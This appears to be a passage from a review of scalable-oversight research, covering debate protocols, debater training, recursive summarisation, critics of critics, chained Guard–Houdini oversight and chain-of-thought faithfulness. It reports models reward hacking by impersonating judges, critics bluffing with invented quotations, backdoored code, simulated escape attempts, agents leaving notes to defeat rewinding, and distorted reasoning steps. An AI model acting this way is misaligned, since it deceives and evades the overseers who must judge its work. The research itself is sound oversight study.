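Guan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. In place of human judgment, they used a small image classifier that predicted the digit from six pixels of an image and was right about 59% of the time. The full task was to run the classifier on many different sets of six pixels and report whether a majority of its predictions matched a proposed digit. The table gives medians over up to 50 images, with the chance of accepting a false result set at about one in a trillion.

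| Consultations in the full task | Consultations by the checker | Checker's time, relative to doing the full task |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 |
| 1,024 | 74 | 2,081 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 1.17 |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 0.39 |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 |

The median stayed between 74 and 80 at all ten sizes tested. The formula already predicts this impressive saving. The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32 throughout, and with ε at 0.31, 77 random checks are enough for the chosen error rate. The test mainly shows that the method runs at this scale. On the largest tasks, Alice took about 60 times as long as doing the task directly. However, the consultations were simple table lookups, and the comparison would be much more favourable if each one took a person's time.

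Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the task was easy. They chose images for which the smallest version was fairly robust and drew the sets of pixels at random, whereas a dishonest debater would choose misleading ones. For a simple majority, the checker could have estimated the result without Alice, using about as many random consultations. The method becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers or when the task does more than count the answers, but the experiment included neither case.

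Rewinding also fails if Alice can leave herself a note. An AI agent that can write to a shared file, message another agent or post online could record which entries the checker has asked for, then check that record after the restart. The saved state therefore has to include everything the model can write to, along with the source of any random choices it makes. This is manageable for a model in a sealed environment, but much harder for an agent working on a company's systems.

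### What independence and commitment can do

All these methods use independence, commitment, or both. Parts are *independent* if the correct answer to one does not depend on the answers given to the others, so Alice gains little elsewhere by changing one answer. She is *committed* if she has fixed her answers before she learns which of them somebody will check, so she can't change them once she knows. The more the parts depend on one another, the more an overseer needs commitment.

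Outside the formal setting, this suggests first fixing the parts that the largest number of other parts depend on. In a research review, these would be the definitions, the rules for including studies and the list of studies found. An overseer can ask an AI for all of these, along with its full working, before saying which parts will be checked. The overseer can also put follow-up questions to a fresh copy of the AI. No theorem establishes how much this helps with an ordinary report, but it takes little extra work.

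Neither property would have exposed the double entry in the company's accounts. The two departments' totals can be checked independently, and the bookkeeper could have signed both a year in advance. In the single-prover methods, a mathematical proof covers everything that connects the human answers to the output, so it would expose the double entry if the task description required each invoice to be counted once. But in an ordinary report, many of those connections are matters of judgment.

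The checker also needs that description. Chen and colleagues assume that the overseer knows the procedure and lacks only the time to carry it out. They leave open what to do when people cannot describe how to perform the task, which may be true of some of the work overseers most want to hand to AI.

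## What happens when models are trained to win debates

The theorems about debate describe debaters who already play as well as they can. Real models have to learn to play, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many arguments and training makes the ones that earned a reward more likely. In debate, the reward comes from the judge's verdict, so the model learns whatever wins, which could be honest argument or a way of fooling the judge.

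Most experiments also don't divide the claim. In the prime-counting debate, Alice and Bob keep dividing the claim until the judge has a single number to test. In nearly all the debates that researchers have run with language models, the judge reads a whole answer and some arguments about it. These experiments can show what an opponent adds, but not whether dividing the claim helps.

### Debates about a text the judge could not read

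Early studies gave the debaters a text and hid it from the judge, much as Ought had done with its reviews. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people argued about science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The judge chose between two answers after seeing only the debaters' arguments and short quotations. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with one adviser. These judges had started with no strong opinion, so the result may not hold for judges who already favour an answer, the problem that *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies.

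The judges with a single adviser saw more of the story than the judges of debates did, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%. In 52% of their mistakes, they had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was hiding it, whereas an opponent could have quoted it. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser, partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers.

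Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used better prompting and newer models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and did find that judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 54% after hearing one adviser. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 78%. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This raised the judges' accuracy in debates but lowered it with a single adviser.

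Much of debate's benefit may have come from showing the judge hidden evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine tasks. On the tasks that hid nothing from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. They also let a single adviser choose which answer to defend, and the judge believed the adviser equally often whether the choice was right or wrong. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge was much better at spotting a wrong choice.

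In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), researchers trained debaters against copies of themselves. This made judges more accurate, but training single advisers did not.

### A training run that divided the claim

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, June 2026) seems to describe the only published training run that divides the claim, and the run was small. Models were trained to play prover-estimator debate, in which Alice divides her claim into parts and Bob assigns a probability to each. The questions were multiple-choice, about passages that often ran to several thousand words, and Alice started by claiming that a particular answer was correct. When the debate reached a subclaim that wasn't divided further, stronger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) checked it several times and took a majority vote.

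Both players began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Guan and Hou trained Bob in each of up to 100 rounds to lower his Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth. Giving 80% to a true subclaim scores 0.04, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Every fifth round they also trained Alice, rewarding her for finding subclaims that Bob had misjudged and for divisions that led to correct answers.

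Neither player learned much. Bob's scores varied almost as much as they had without any training, and his accuracy stayed near 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her model also changed little during training, so she played much as she had before. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to train for 120 rounds.

A debate from the 3-billion-parameter version shows how the divisions went wrong. Alice's first subclaim did not represent the claim it was meant to support, and the leaf was not directly connected to that subclaim. Bob's estimates were close to 50% at every level, even though he could see the whole passage.

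Such drift also spoils the training, because the verdict on the leaf supplied the labels for the claims above it. If the question is why a character left home, and Alice's divisions end with "the house had a garden", the judges can correctly confirm the garden, but their verdict is not evidence of why the character left. Bob's label then has little to do with his estimate, and Alice's reward or penalty has little to do with her answer. Guan and Hou describe a chain in which poor divisions make the feedback noisier, which makes Bob's estimates worse, which leaves Alice with even less to learn from.

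Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural and not just a matter of scale, because rules under which honest play wins do not ensure that training will lead to honest play. They may be right, but results from such small models are weak evidence, and they list model size among the limitations. Their abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, yet Alice barely changed, so we can't learn from this experiment what she would do once she had learned to exploit the rules. They planned comparisons with a single model and with ordinary debate but did not report the resulting accuracy.

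The experiment did not test the protection against obfuscated arguments either. The trees were shallow, and nobody planted hidden flaws in them. As evidence of stability, Guan and Hou looked at whether subclaims stayed related to the claims above them. In the theorem, however, an argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities cannot overturn its conclusion, and an argument can be unstable even when all its subclaims are relevant. The experiment does suggest that a model that starts out unable to divide a claim sensibly will not easily learn to do so from wins and losses, especially when the reward does not directly penalise irrelevant subclaims.

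### One model proposes and another criticises

Training has worked better in debates that don't split the claim into parts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The same model learned to write solutions as Alice and to criticise them as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If Alice got six votes, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

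When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, she impersonated the judge or a critic in about 90% of her solutions. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob there to object, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held up after peaking at 74.7%. Her peak was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers trained her directly on the answer key. The lasting accuracy probably matters more than the two extra points, because on real tasks without an answer key, nobody would know to stop training at the peak.

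However, Bob did not become honest. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded only when the judge voted against Alice. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Some of his objections were to real gaps in her reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited him to between 50 and 150 words. They think a critic will learn to fool the judge unless something restrains it. The limit also makes it harder for Bob to explain a subtle mistake.

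In 2026, another team trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, using a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters for both debaters and a much weaker Llama model as the judge. In one version, Alice proposed a solution, Bob criticised it, Alice replied, and Bob had the last word. Alice's solutions became more accurate during training, and with this judge they improved more than they did without a critic. But after about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions. Bob had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not he had found a mistake. Sometimes he called a solution correct in his first turn and attacked it in his last, when Alice could no longer answer.

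A stronger judge gave in more slowly, but debate then had no clear advantage over training without a critic. The published curves show only one run of each version, so some of the differences may be luck. The team also spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic.

Alice improved while her judge got worse, which can happen if the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose it accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but it still accepts them four times as often as wrong ones, so training continues to favour them. This is tolerable if people only want Alice's solutions and discard the debates, but an overseer who relied on the same judge to approve finished work would reject most of the good work.

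Bob's behaviour follows from his reward. In the theorems, a perfect judge cannot be persuaded to reject a true answer, so Bob gains nothing by bluffing. When the judge makes mistakes, a baseless attack sometimes wins, while an honest concession always loses. One possible remedy is to penalise Bob when Alice can show that his criticism is baseless. Another is to have both make their final statements at the same time, so that Bob no longer has the last word.

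Some evidence suggests that giving Alice the last word helps. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge became more reliable and her accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the normal judge. Unfortunately, she had learned to use capital letters and accusations too. With the normal judge, her reply made no difference.

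A critic can also lead a judge to check less. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested untrained models on programming and logic puzzles, and let the critic agree or disagree with each answer. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic helped the judge accept fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked far less once they had a critic's opinion, and tended to summarise the criticism instead of verifying it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, an overseer can easily test whether it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does, and whether the judge keeps checking.

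### Numbered steps and final answers

Kenton and colleagues also tried to make Alice's solutions easier to check, without a critic, by having her write short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The same judge still read the whole solution, so the experiment tested a change in format, without having the steps checked separately.

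Even in their debates, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Finding one false step doesn't settle that, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. If Bob points out a real mistake, the judge may therefore have to solve the problem from the beginning, which debate is supposed to spare it. In debates that divide the claim, the rules determine what follows from a false leaf, so the judge can stop once it finds one.

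### Choosing the most persuasive of many arguments

Researchers can imitate some effects of training with less compute by generating many arguments and keeping those the judge rates highest. The research group Arcadia Alignment did this in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 28 programming, visual-puzzle and formal-proof questions. For each question, the model wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. Choosing the solution most likely to win imitates training Alice, and choosing the most damaging criticism imitates training Bob.

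On the programming questions, Alice won more often but was right less often when her solutions were chosen by the judge's opinion alone. Adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the most damaging criticism instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference on average, which is surprising if debate works because each side pushes the other to improve. Letting Alice reply helped on the programming questions and visual puzzles but lowered her accuracy on the formal proofs.

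One of the published examples shows that what persuades a judge can differ from what is correct. A program used a formula for the average number of steps that a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. An ordinary criticism did not include a case where the formula was wrong, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The most damaging criticism used a network of three points, one in the centre and one on either side. The formula gives 6 steps for this network, but the critic said the true figure was 4, and the judge then gave the program no chance of being right.

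The true figure is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first point and four more, on average, to reach the other. The critic was right that the formula fails, but its calculation was also wrong. The judge evidently responded to a concrete counterexample without checking the arithmetic.

Kenton and colleagues disagree with Arcadia Alignment about whether the critic needs training. In their early trials, debates with a critic that did not learn did no better than training without a critic. The two results may be compatible. During long training, Alice can discover tricks that she would almost never have tried at first, such as impersonating the judge, and an untrained critic may fail to counter them. Such tricks are unlikely to appear among 50 ordinary solutions. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method could miss ways of fooling the judge that work on every question.

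### Can debaters learn a winning argument?

A true answer may have a winning argument that the debaters never find. The theoretical paper *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who face a series of questions and hear only the judge's verdict on each debate. They don't know what will convince the judge, and nobody tells them the true answers.

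In one example, the same yes-or-no question is debated repeatedly. Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments. With the good argument, the judge gives the right verdict whatever Bob says, and with the bad one, the judge believes Bob. Alice starts with a random choice and changes it only when she loses. If Bob contradicts her wrong answers, she loses and tries something else, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. If Bob agrees with her instead, there is a one-in-four chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, in which case she wins every debate and is wrong every time.

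Bob might well agree. The usual goal is to minimise his worst-case losses, but he would lose every debate against a perfect Alice whatever he said, so that goal gives him no reason to disagree. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses he could have avoided, which solves the problem in this example but not in general. In another example, opponents who follow that rule can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

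Wrong verdicts also do more harm in debate than wrong answers do in ordinary learning. A learner trained on mostly correct answers can often reduce its error rate to roughly the error rate of those answers. In debate, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *kd*, where *k* is the number of wrong verdicts and *d* is the number of mistakes that the best debaters would make with a perfect judge. Each wrong verdict can therefore lead to more mistakes when the debaters' task is harder to learn.

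The paper proves that a winning argument can exist without opposed debaters learning to use it. A way of dividing a claim could be an argument in the paper's model, but the model has no decomposition tree and the paper reports no experiments. How often real AI models would fail to learn a winning division is an open question.

### Predictions about division

The experiments support the prediction that wrong answers are harder to defend against an opponent, at least on questions with a known answer. But they do not support the hope that both debaters will learn to be honest, because Bob was rewarded whenever the judge believed his bluffs.

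The predictions about division remain almost untested. No published experiment seems to have used the same judge to compare trained debaters who divide a claim with equally capable ones who leave it whole. Nor has anyone shown in training that honest debaters win with stable arguments where they would lose with fragile ones, or that limiting ρ leads models to offer more stable arguments. Arcadia Alignment wants to study rules that reward splitting a problem into simpler subclaims, but the number of samples its method needs grows exponentially with depth.

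Guan and Hou suggest building up to such a test in stages. Researchers would start with leaves that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, and measure how well an untrained model divides claims. They would then train Bob alone until his estimates were reliable, before training Alice against him. Deep trees with deliberately hidden flaws would come last, once both players had learned the game.

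## Oversight in layers: summaries of summaries and critics of critics

A judge in a debate looks directly at some piece of the work, even if only one number or one step. In layered oversight, the person at the top may never look at the work itself. They have to decide whether it is acceptable from a summary of other summaries, or from a verdict on someone else's verdict.

Overseers can stack layers by dividing the work, so that each layer combines the results from the layer below, or by dividing the judging, so that each layer checks the checks made below it. The person at the top can't see a detail that a lower layer left out of its results, or a fault that no lower checker reported.

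### A novel in two hundred pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could process only about 1,500 words at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 450 words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Most books took three rounds of merging. The model's input also included summaries of the earlier text to help it follow the story.

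People trained the model by writing summaries themselves or choosing the better of two. They checked each summary only against the text the model had summarised. At the lowest level that was a passage from the book, but at higher levels it was a set of other summaries, which they had to take as true. This saved a lot of reading, and Wu and colleagues estimated that each example based on a whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much. They would have liked to let people consult the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, but decided against it because of GPT-3's short context and the extra complexity.

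The final test used 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. On average, its summaries scored well below the human ones. They also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage because errors from every stage had accumulated, so rating the stages separately would have made the system look better than it was.

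Some of these errors started in the bottom layer. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. Every layer above then worked from that mistake. Wu and colleagues point out that a person with access to the tree can trace an isolated fact like this back to the original text, but here the passage seems to support the wrong reading.

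Omissions are worse because they leave nothing to trace. A clue in chapter 3 of a mystery may look trivial and be left out of that chapter's summary, then turn out to matter in chapter 30. Resentment that builds up through small remarks may be a major theme of a novel without being important enough for the summary of any one chapter. The fully trained model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* begins with his election as president. Nothing in it would lead a reader to suspect that it leaves out his childhood, his marriage and his years in the Senate, which take up much of the best human summary.

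Training on the higher layers did not help much. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that merged them did about as well as one trained on full trees of summaries. Higher layers are hard to train because each improvement in the lower layers changes the text they receive.

*FABLES* (2024) tested later models on summaries of 26 recent books. It hired people who had already read the books for pleasure, and they judged 3,158 claims from the summaries. All the models also frequently omitted key events, details and themes, and even the strongest gave too much weight to the ends of books.

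One remedy is to send some of the original text up with the summaries. Ou and Lapata (2025) tested this in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, using novels, court documents and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The version that most often did best sent up both a summary and key sentences from the source. When source passages replaced the summaries entirely, one score for agreement with the original novel rose by about 10 points, but that score is automated and naturally favours text copied from the book. In all these versions, each layer chose its passages from those the layer below had sent up, so a clue dropped at the bottom layer would still be missing at the top.

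### A tree that never exists in full

The book summariser is a simple case of iterated amplification, in which a person combines a model's answers to subquestions and the model learns from the result. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the model starts by answering at random, so the person can rely only on their own ability. The model first learns to answer the easiest questions. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by dividing them into easy ones, and the model learns from those answers too.

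One of their toy tasks amounts to working out where a card ends up when the same shuffle is repeated up to 64 times. Someone who can get reliable answers for 32 repetitions can solve the problem for 64 by asking where the card is after the first 32, and then where another 32 would take it from there. Learning to divide questions this way took tens of thousands of examples, compared with tens of millions for ordinary training on correct answers.

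The drawback for an overseer is that the full tree never exists. Each round of training makes only one division, and the finished model answers directly, without needing any. It may use a completely different method from the one that produced its training examples. An overseer can trace a sentence from the book summariser down to a passage, but an amplified model provides only its answer and perhaps the answers to one set of subquestions.

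Obfuscated arguments are therefore a problem here too, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they affect many recursive methods as well as debate. Suppose someone asks about the prime factors of RSA-2048 and divides the question at X, as the dishonest debater did. The model can't answer either half and guesses "no" both times. A debate opponent who knew the number was not prime would at least object, but nobody does in amplification, and the model learns the false answer and may use it to answer harder questions in later rounds.

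The person at the top can't tell a bad division from a good one without reading the subquestions at each level. For a book of 200 passages, that takes a few days. A deep amplified tree has far too many leaves to read, and no record of them exists. A model that always admitted when it was guessing would avoid the problem, but the person at the top would need some way to know that the model was doing this.

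### When a critique is easier to judge than the work

Recursive reward modelling, Leike and colleagues' form of recursive oversight, uses AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. In one of their examples, a system runs experiments and writes a research paper. A second system reviews whether the experiments were done properly and whether the paper is clear, new and accurate, and the user relies on these reviews to train the first system. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers only have to evaluate the people who report to them, with help from other teams. In this comparison, the user heads the company, but also trains individual employees and teaches managers how to evaluate.

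Proponents of layered oversight hope to show by induction that it is safe, proving that the first level is safe and that each added level preserves safety. This requires a limit on how much errors can grow from one level to the next, and it requires that evaluating an evaluation be easier than evaluating the work.

A critic's evaluation is often easier to check when it reports a fault. If a critic writes that the sign in line 14 of a proof should be a minus, someone can check line 14 and the lines it depends on. But if the critic writes that the proof has no errors, the only way to check is to look for errors, which was the critic's job. We should therefore expect layers of critics to be good at removing false alarms but much worse at finding faults that the lowest layer missed.

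In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into false alarms when they trained a model to critique and grade mathematical proofs. The model gave each proof 0, ½ or 1, and received more reward the closer its grade was to an expert's. It could therefore receive full reward for grading a flawed proof correctly while citing a flaw that wasn't there. Shao and colleagues had experts grade the critiques too, trained a second critic on those grades, and multiplied the first model's reward by the second critic's score. The average quality score of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second critic itself assigned those scores. The accuracy of the proof grades stayed the same, so an overseer who saw only those grades would not have noticed any difference.

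Shao and colleagues then used the two levels to label new proofs without human help. The first critic examined each proof many times, and the second checked every fault it reported. If the second critic confirmed no faults, the proof received full marks. A flaw that escapes every first-level check therefore never reaches the second level, and the flawed proof becomes a training example labelled as correct. Repeated checking should make this rarer, but it would not help with a kind of flaw that the first critic never recognises. Shao and colleagues found that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

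*EnGRICH* (2026) describes a way to make omissions visible. One model learns from human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a piece of work should cover. Another model then marks whether a critique covers each point correctly, gets it wrong or leaves it out. The second level can then check a specific omission, but only if the missing point is on the list.

### Critics of critics, tested on people and models

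*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each further level of criticism is easier than the one before. The researchers recruited 32 graduates to work on multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, with 64 questions in each subject. Some answered directly. Others saw two of these answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and chose their own answer. Others did the same with two critiques, and in two subjects the researchers added a further level.

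| What each person did | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 66.3% | 49.1% |
| Judged two answers | 82.5% | 58.1% |
| Judged two critiques | 90.6% | 60.9% |
| Judged two critiques of critiques | 93.8% | 67.2% |
| Majority vote of seven direct answers | 85.9% | 57.0% |

The last row is a fairer comparison than the first, because the highest level draws on seven pieces of work. In that row, the advantage is about 8 points in mathematics and 10 in English, or five to seven questions. People also became more confident at each level and usually took no longer. But these critics could see the question and all the earlier answers and critiques. The experiment therefore shows that criticism can help someone who still has the work in front of them, but it did not measure how well someone would do with only the final critique.

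The researchers also had people judge AI models' answers and critiques on questions too hard for most participants. In mathematics, people were right 44% of the time on their own, 69% after seeing two answers from the stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, 70% after judging its critiques, and 66% after judging its critiques of critiques. Accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four combinations of model and subject. With 64 questions, such changes could easily be due to chance, but there is little sign that the higher levels added much.

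Wen, Lou and colleagues had also removed every question the model always got right or always got wrong. That made sense for an experiment about telling good answers from bad ones, but it excluded the cases in which an overseer most needs help, where the model is always wrong and its critiques are likely to agree with its answers.

When models criticised their own work without human help, they mostly gained little. Further layers of criticism rarely produced a right answer once both inputs were wrong. On harder questions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 98.4% of the time after reading two correct answers, 55.5% after one correct and one wrong, and 1.1% after two wrong ones. At the third level of criticism, two wrong inputs still led to a right answer only 1.3% of the time. These models are small and old by current standards, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

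A critique can also influence everyone who relies on it. In a small case study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people using the same AI-written critique rated a conference paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Someone who saw only the new ratings might think four people had independently reached similar opinions. The AI found no fault in its own critique, but a reviewer who went back to the manuscript warned that the critique could be biased.

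### How long should a chain of overseers be?

Another reason to add layers is that the overseer may be much less capable than the system it oversees. A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then become the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well such chains would work.

They started with single steps, in games between a *Guard*, which oversees, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get past it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a malfunction in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company. Engels and colleagues gave each model a rating as Guard and another as Houdini, on the scale that chess players use.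 If these ratings are E<sub>G</sub> and E<sub>H</sub>, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

A Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues estimated how the ratings in each game rise with a model's general ability, which they measured using ratings based on users' votes. For a chain, they multiplied the chances of success at every step, because a single failure breaks the chain.

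The next table applies their formula to two invented games. In both, the final Houdini is 800 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, and extra ability helps both roles equally. In one game, the Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, while in the other neither has an advantage.

| Steps in the chain | Chance of success, Guard has advantage | Chance of success, no advantage |
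|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Adding steps makes the contest at each step more even, but it also creates more points where oversight can fail. When the Guard has an advantage over an equally capable opponent, a few added steps help a lot, but too many start to reduce the chance that oversight succeeds. Without that advantage, every added step makes success less likely.

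Engels and colleagues estimated how often the best possible chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points in the four real games. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they were lower for larger gaps. Even the Debate figure is poor, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Stronger Houdinis won more often in Backdoor Code because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were harder to spot.

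These percentages are rough guides at best, because the models were playing simple games under instructions to deceive and nobody ran a complete chain. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors at one step could make errors at later steps more or less likely. For example, a Houdini that has fooled its Guard would become the next Guard, and might then let its successor through on purpose. The more useful result is probably that adding layers is worthwhile only if overseeing is easier than evading for models of equal ability.

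### Teaching a model to choose the parts

In the book experiment, a program cut the text at roughly fixed lengths, whether or not that helped anyone check the summary. A model could instead learn which divisions help people. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 30 programmers, who spent 177 hours repairing faulty programs written by GPT-4.

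The researchers first measured how quickly programmers repaired the same program when it was divided in different ways. They scored each division by the share of tests the program passed, added up over the repair session, so a division scored well if programmers fixed the program early. They then gave GPT-4 examples of good and bad divisions, with the programmers' comments, and had it criticise, revise and rank new ones.

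With these divisions, non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs, up from 30.0% without them, and experts repaired 90%, up from 56.7%. Non-experts also reached the same level of partial success in 12 minutes instead of 40. A simple rule that put every loop and condition into its own piece helped less. Any division helped very little on easy problems.

Some of the useful divisions exposed omissions. In one program, the model put two special cases into separate, clearly named pieces, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing. In another, a piece that opened or closed a single door made it obvious that the program treated each door separately, even though the doors in the problem affected one another. The judges of Ought's film reviews had often failed to notice such gaps. The programmers had some advantages over the judges. They could see the whole program, and they didn't have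 to decide whether to trust it, because every program in the test was faulty.

People were surprisingly bad at predicting which divisions would help. Choosing the better of two, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5, after seeing examples of earlier repairs, was right 62.5% of the time. Overseers who choose a division because it looks tidy may therefore be choosing more or less at random.

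In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check claims against documents by asking and answering a series of questions. The rewards directly penalised irrelevant questions, unlike those of Guan and Hou, whose debaters had drifted into irrelevant subclaims. A judge model had to reach the correct verdict from the answers, without seeing the document. The researchers also removed each question in turn. A question scored well if removing it made the judge wrong, and badly if removing it made the judge right. The worst question set the score for the whole series, so good questions could not offset a misleading one.

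They had first tried asking the judge to rate each question's relevance, but it gave nearly all of them about 0.9, including some that barely related to the claim. The trained model reached 86.3% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false claims) on the kinds of claims it had trained on and 69.8% on others, about as good as models four times its size. Its questions still had to satisfy another model, so it may have learned to avoid whatever that judge overlooks. Training also mostly relies on knowing the correct verdict, which is unavailable for work that people can't evaluate.

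*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a planner that divides a task into subtasks simple enough for a human-level AI to solve and judge, then assembles the solutions. The planner's reward depends on whether the subtasks pass and whether a separate program accepts the final result. The human-level AI is meant to have values close to people's, and people can update it as their values change.

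The weak point is how the subtasks are put together. Suppose an AI agent has to book a restaurant for a group. Its three subtasks are to ask someone for their favourite restaurants, find one that everybody likes, and book a table. A good plan does them in that order and makes one booking. A bad plan asks each person in turn, books a table at every restaurant they mention, and only then looks for one that everybody likes. With six people and three favourites each, that could mean as many as 18 bookings. Every subtask is sound in both plans, and both could also pass a final check that the group has a table somewhere they all like.

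Mai and colleagues suggest restricting how a planner may combine subtasks. In this example, forbidding one loop inside another would have ruled out the bad plan. They also warn against making the subtasks too simple, because the difficulty then moves to combining them, which nobody checks. Finally, they suggest having the human-level AI judge a summary of the whole plan, though the summary might leave out the extra bookings.

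Mai and colleagues use the term *part-to-complete generalization* for the hope that if each part of a task is done soundly, the whole will be sound too. They expect this to hold to some extent, but they ran no experiments. The project's web page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, lists it as a central question. To measure it, they suggest using tasks that experts can still judge as a whole. Non-experts would give feedback on the parts, and experts would then check how often the finished work was unsound anyway.

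## Whether the steps shown are the steps that produced the answer

A model can reach an answer first and write the steps afterwards. In that case, an overseer who checks every step has checked only an explanation, which may give little idea of how the model will answer the next question. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the steps shown are the steps that produced the answer.

Whether the steps shown produced the answer matters less when they prove it, because a valid proof holds however the model found it. But the steps in a forecast or a recommendation usually only make the conclusion plausible, and a capable model can write plausible steps for more than one conclusion.

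Suppose the request for the company's total spending includes a remark that the manager expects about 480,000. A model that writes all its steps in a single context, as a *chain of thought*, has that remark available at every step. It could list 300,000 and 200,000 but ignore them and answer 480,000. It could also report 280,000 for department A so that the steps add up to 480,000. A checker with the ledger would catch either error. But if the steps are judgments, such as how serious a flaw in a study is, the checker may have nothing to compare them with.

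### Fewer routes for a hidden reason

Separate contexts make both tricks harder. One worker sees only department A's ledger, another sees only department B's, and a program adds up their answers. Neither worker has read the manager's remark, so neither has a reason to distort a figure, and the program's total has to come from the figures it receives.

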